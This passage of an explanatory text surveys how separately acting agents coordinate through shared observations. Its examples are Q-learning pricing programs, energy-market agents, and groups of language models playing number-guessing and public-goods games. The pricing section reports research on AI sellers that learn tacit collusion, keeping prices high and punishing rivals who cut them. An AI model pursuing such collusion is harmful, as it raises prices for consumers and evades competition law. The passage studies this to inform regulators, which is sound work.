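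Agreement about the return doesn't guarantee compatible actions either. In the corridor, robot A valued (left, left) at 10.01 and robot B valued (right, right) at 10.01, so their Q-value gap was zero even though they blocked each other.

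## Does the same mechanism appear in pricing algorithms and language-model agents?

Two shops that set prices separately but can see each other's recent prices are decoupled agents with a shared observation. In simulations, pricing programs in this position learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Groups of language models can also coordinate when they see only a signal about the group's result, though less reliably. Unlike a robot's motors, each shop has its own reward. Language models may share a goal, but in most of the experiments nobody had trained them on the task.

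### Why rival sellers need to see past prices

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every period. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A prices low** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the sellers were a team maximising total profit, each would do best to price high whatever the other did, and neither would need to observe anything. When each seller keeps its own profit, a low price always earns more in the current period. Sellers who can't see past prices therefore both price low and earn 5.

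Sellers who see last period's prices can follow another rule: price high if the two prices matched, and low if they differed. A seller who undercuts earns 14 instead of 10, then 5 instead of 10 while both prices are low, and then 10 again. Undercutting gains 4 now and loses 5 one period later, so it doesn't pay if the discount factor γ is above 0.8. The seller who undercut also has no reason to price high while the other prices low, since that earns 2 instead of 5 and prolongs the price war.

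Both sellers still choose separately, so their joint policy is factored. Last period's prices record what each seller did, much as velocity recorded the thrusters' past pushes. That record only had to help the thrusters agree, but for the sellers it also has to make defection costly.

### What simulated sellers learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether learning programs find such rules by themselves in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two Q-learners sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price for one period, was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.9. Each learner chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the joint optimum, and observed both prices from the previous period. Each learner therefore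 had 225 states and 3,375 scores, one for each price in each state.

The learners started by pricing at random and explored less over time, choosing a random price with probability ε = e^(−βt) in period *t*. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so each learner still explored 37 percent of the time after 250,000 periods and 2 percent after a million. A session ended when neither learner's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

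The *profit gain* compares the sellers' average profit after training with two benchmarks, the competitive profit *π*ᴺ and the profit under full collusion *π*ᴹ:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

The average gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, it was between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Market | Average profit gain |
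|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70% to 80% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Two sellers who discount the future heavily (γ = 0.35) | 16% |

When the learners could not observe past prices, the gain fell to slightly more than the price grid alone can produce. The grid can produce a gain of up to about 12 percent because it doesn't contain the exact competitive price, so the learners may settle on the next price up.

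High prices alone don't prove collusion, so Calvano and colleagues also tested how trained sellers respond to a price cut. They forced one seller to undercut for a single period and then let both follow their learned rules. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the undercutting seller's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering, which is consistent with punishment but not with prices simply drifting back to their old level.

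The sellers learned temporary punishments because permanent ones would trap both sellers at low prices after the first exploratory price cut. In 92 percent of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices whichever of the 225 states they started from.

### Mistakes, slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

Learners may also charge high prices because they have learned badly. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learners choosing how much to produce held back output, which raises prices, and held back more when they had no memory and could not punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated each seller's best response to its rival's final rule. In about half the sessions, both sellers were playing a best response along the path they followed, and the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2 percent. In states that the trained sellers rarely reached, their choices were worse,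 and the loss was about 2 percent.

The starting scores also affected the outcome, though the gain stayed well above 70 percent in every version. When the learners began with very high scores for every price and never explored at random, they colluded almost perfectly. High starting scores make untried prices look attractive, so the learners try them all systematically. This is a kind of optimism, but it acts through the initial scores rather than through the updates, as in optimistic Q-learning.

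Training time is a more serious objection. With settings in the middle of the grid, sessions took 850,000 periods on average to settle. At five minutes per period, that is about eight years. Sellers' profits rose above the competitive level much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulator first, though a simulator can't reproduce the particular rival the program will meet.

To measure how much this matters, Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers from different sessions and switched off exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. The new pairs then adapted in less than a tenth of the original training time, but ended with a somewhat lower gain than the original pairs. This cross-play test, of the kind used for cooperative teams, shows that the sellers' conventions were largely specific to each pair. All the sellers ran the same learning algorithm,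 so the test probably understates how hard it is to coordinate with a rival that runs different software.

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and these sellers made none. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which isn't possible with a human manager. Forcing a rival to cut its price would be a natural test, because it shows whether the program punishes the rival.

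### Putting the group's results into each agent's reward

Sellers learn punishments because each is rewarded only for its own profit. A designer who controls the rewards can instead base them partly on the group's results. *MARLEM* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) simulates local energy markets, where households with solar panels and batteries trade electricity. Every agent sees the same indicators of the market's condition, such as congestion on the power lines and the gap between supply and demand. These indicators also affect each agent's reward, which is higher when the whole market does well.

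The results published with the simulator show that well-placed batteries steady prices even when nobody plans their use. They are not evidence of learned cooperation, because the agents in those runs bid at random.

*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), a later study by the same group, trained agents on a standard 34-node test network. It compared three learning algorithms, each under fully central control, central training with separate execution, and fully separate training. The best fully separate learners reached a coordination score of 91.7 percent relative to the central controller. Their balance of supply and demand also varied 31 percent less than under central training with separate execution. But they relied on imported power, while the central controller arranged more trade between neighbours.

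The study concludes that shared signals give agents enough context to coordinate. But the agents both observe the indicators and receive rewards based on them, so the gain could come from either. A run that kept the rewards but hid the indicators would separate the two effects. The simulator's coordination score is one minus the ratio of imbalance to grid capacity, so a small community on a large grid scores well even with little coordination. If the later study uses the same definition, its 91.7 percent score may partly reflect the size of the grid.

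### Ten language models and one hint

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which each member of a group names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are.

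Agents that respond identically to the shared signal get stuck. Suppose ten agents must guess whole numbers that add up to 87. If all guess 8, the total is 80, and if all guess 9, it is 90. Seven 9s and three 8s would work, but no agent can tell from the feedback which number to choose. Like the robots at the doorway, they need something that distinguishes them.

Randomness can help here because the game continues until the group succeeds. If each agent independently picked 9 with probability 0.7, exactly seven would do so 27 percent of the time, and the group would need about four rounds on average. This fits Riedl's preliminary runs. Raising the model's temperature (the setting that makes its answers more random) from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 percent, while each additional group member lowered them by about 8 percent.

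For the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which is exactly the strategy that fails if everyone follows it identically. A second version also gave each agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. A third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. The success rates of the GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between prompts. Four other models gave these results:

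| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |

Identical searchers can only hit targets divisible by ten, which is one random target in ten, and the smallest model succeeded about that often. Personas helped Qwen3 and Gemini considerably, but thinking about the other agents added nothing more. Differences between agents therefore seem to have mattered more than reasoning about the group.

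Riedl also looked for *synergy*, meaning information that agents' behaviour carries jointly but not individually. One measure asks whether the group's current error *V* predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses *X* do:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive value suggests that the group has structure that its members lack individually. The typical value was above zero under all three prompts, but only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the test, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The evidence was much stronger when the groups were pooled. A different measure, how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, was clearly positive only when agents had to think about others.

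A common signal can inflate these measures, as it can other estimates of coupling, so Riedl compared the groups with simulated binary searchers that don't coordinate. With a finer division of the data, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy beyond that baseline. Their synergy did not exceed a baseline that removed only a trend over time, so the finding depends on the choice of baseline.

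Some Qwen3 agents also misread feedback about the group's total as feedback about their own guess. They reasoned that if 8 was too low and 9 too high, no whole number could be right, and went over the same argument repeatedly. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### How people and models correct an error

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares models with human groups of 2 to 17 players in the same game. In half the games, the feedback also gave the size of the error. Groups had at most 15 rounds, and the table shows the average number used by groups of two or three players.

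| Feedback | Humans | Groups of a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Too high or too low | 9.3 | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| Size of the error as well | 4.3 | 5.0 to 11.3 |

With the poorer signal, the models did slightly better than people, but only people gained much from the richer one. People also improved from game to game, while most of the models did not.

A group that cancelled its error would change its total by −1 for every unit of error. The human groups averaged −0.77 and the models −1.39. After an error of 40, the average human group would therefore be off by about 9 in the next round, and the average model group by about 15 in the other direction. Both errors would keep shrinking, since a group diverges only if its response is stronger than −2. Overreaction of this average size would delay a group by only a round or so, so the models' persistent changes of guess are probably a larger part of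 the problem. Some people, but no model agents, kept the same number for a whole game. The share of people who did so rose from 4 percent in small groups to 19 percent in large ones, which left fewer changing guesses for the rest to adjust to.

Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward one model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its guess. Over training, its chance of doing so rose from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Groups with an intermediate chance of repeating often solved the most games. This makes sense because a group overshoots if everyone moves and can't improve if nobody does. Mixing different models did not help, so not all variety is useful. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

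### When seeing more makes agents do worse

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many peers' past actions agents could see. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games for 20 rounds each. Every agent saw a summary of the group's last result. The researchers also added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. With 90 links, every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

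More links helped in the number-guessing game, where all the agents want the same thing, but hurt in a public-goods game, where each agent decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group earned the most in the public-goods game with no links, because agents that saw low contributions lowered their own. In a version where the group earned nothing unless contributions reached a threshold, its total fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to about 3,570, then dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding but also help agents reach the threshold together.

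More observation hurt in all three games where individual and group interests conflicted, and in none of the three where they broadly agreed. The statistical test of this pattern gives *p* = 0.05, the lowest value possible with three games in each group. The study covers only one small model.

The layout of the links mattered mainly in the games with conflicting interests. With the number of links fixed at 40, the worst layout split the agents into two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, and it reduced the group's total by 13 to 33 percent compared with the best layout. Ilami and Heydari think bad habits became entrenched within each cluster because little information from the rest of the group reached it.

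Seeing past actions thus had opposite effects on the sellers and on the language models in the public-goods game. The sellers had hundreds of thousands of periods to learn that a price cut brings a price war, while the language models had 20 rounds with no training between rounds and mostly copied what they saw. A visible record of past actions can support cooperation between agents with conflicting interests only if the agents' responses to it make defection unprofitable.
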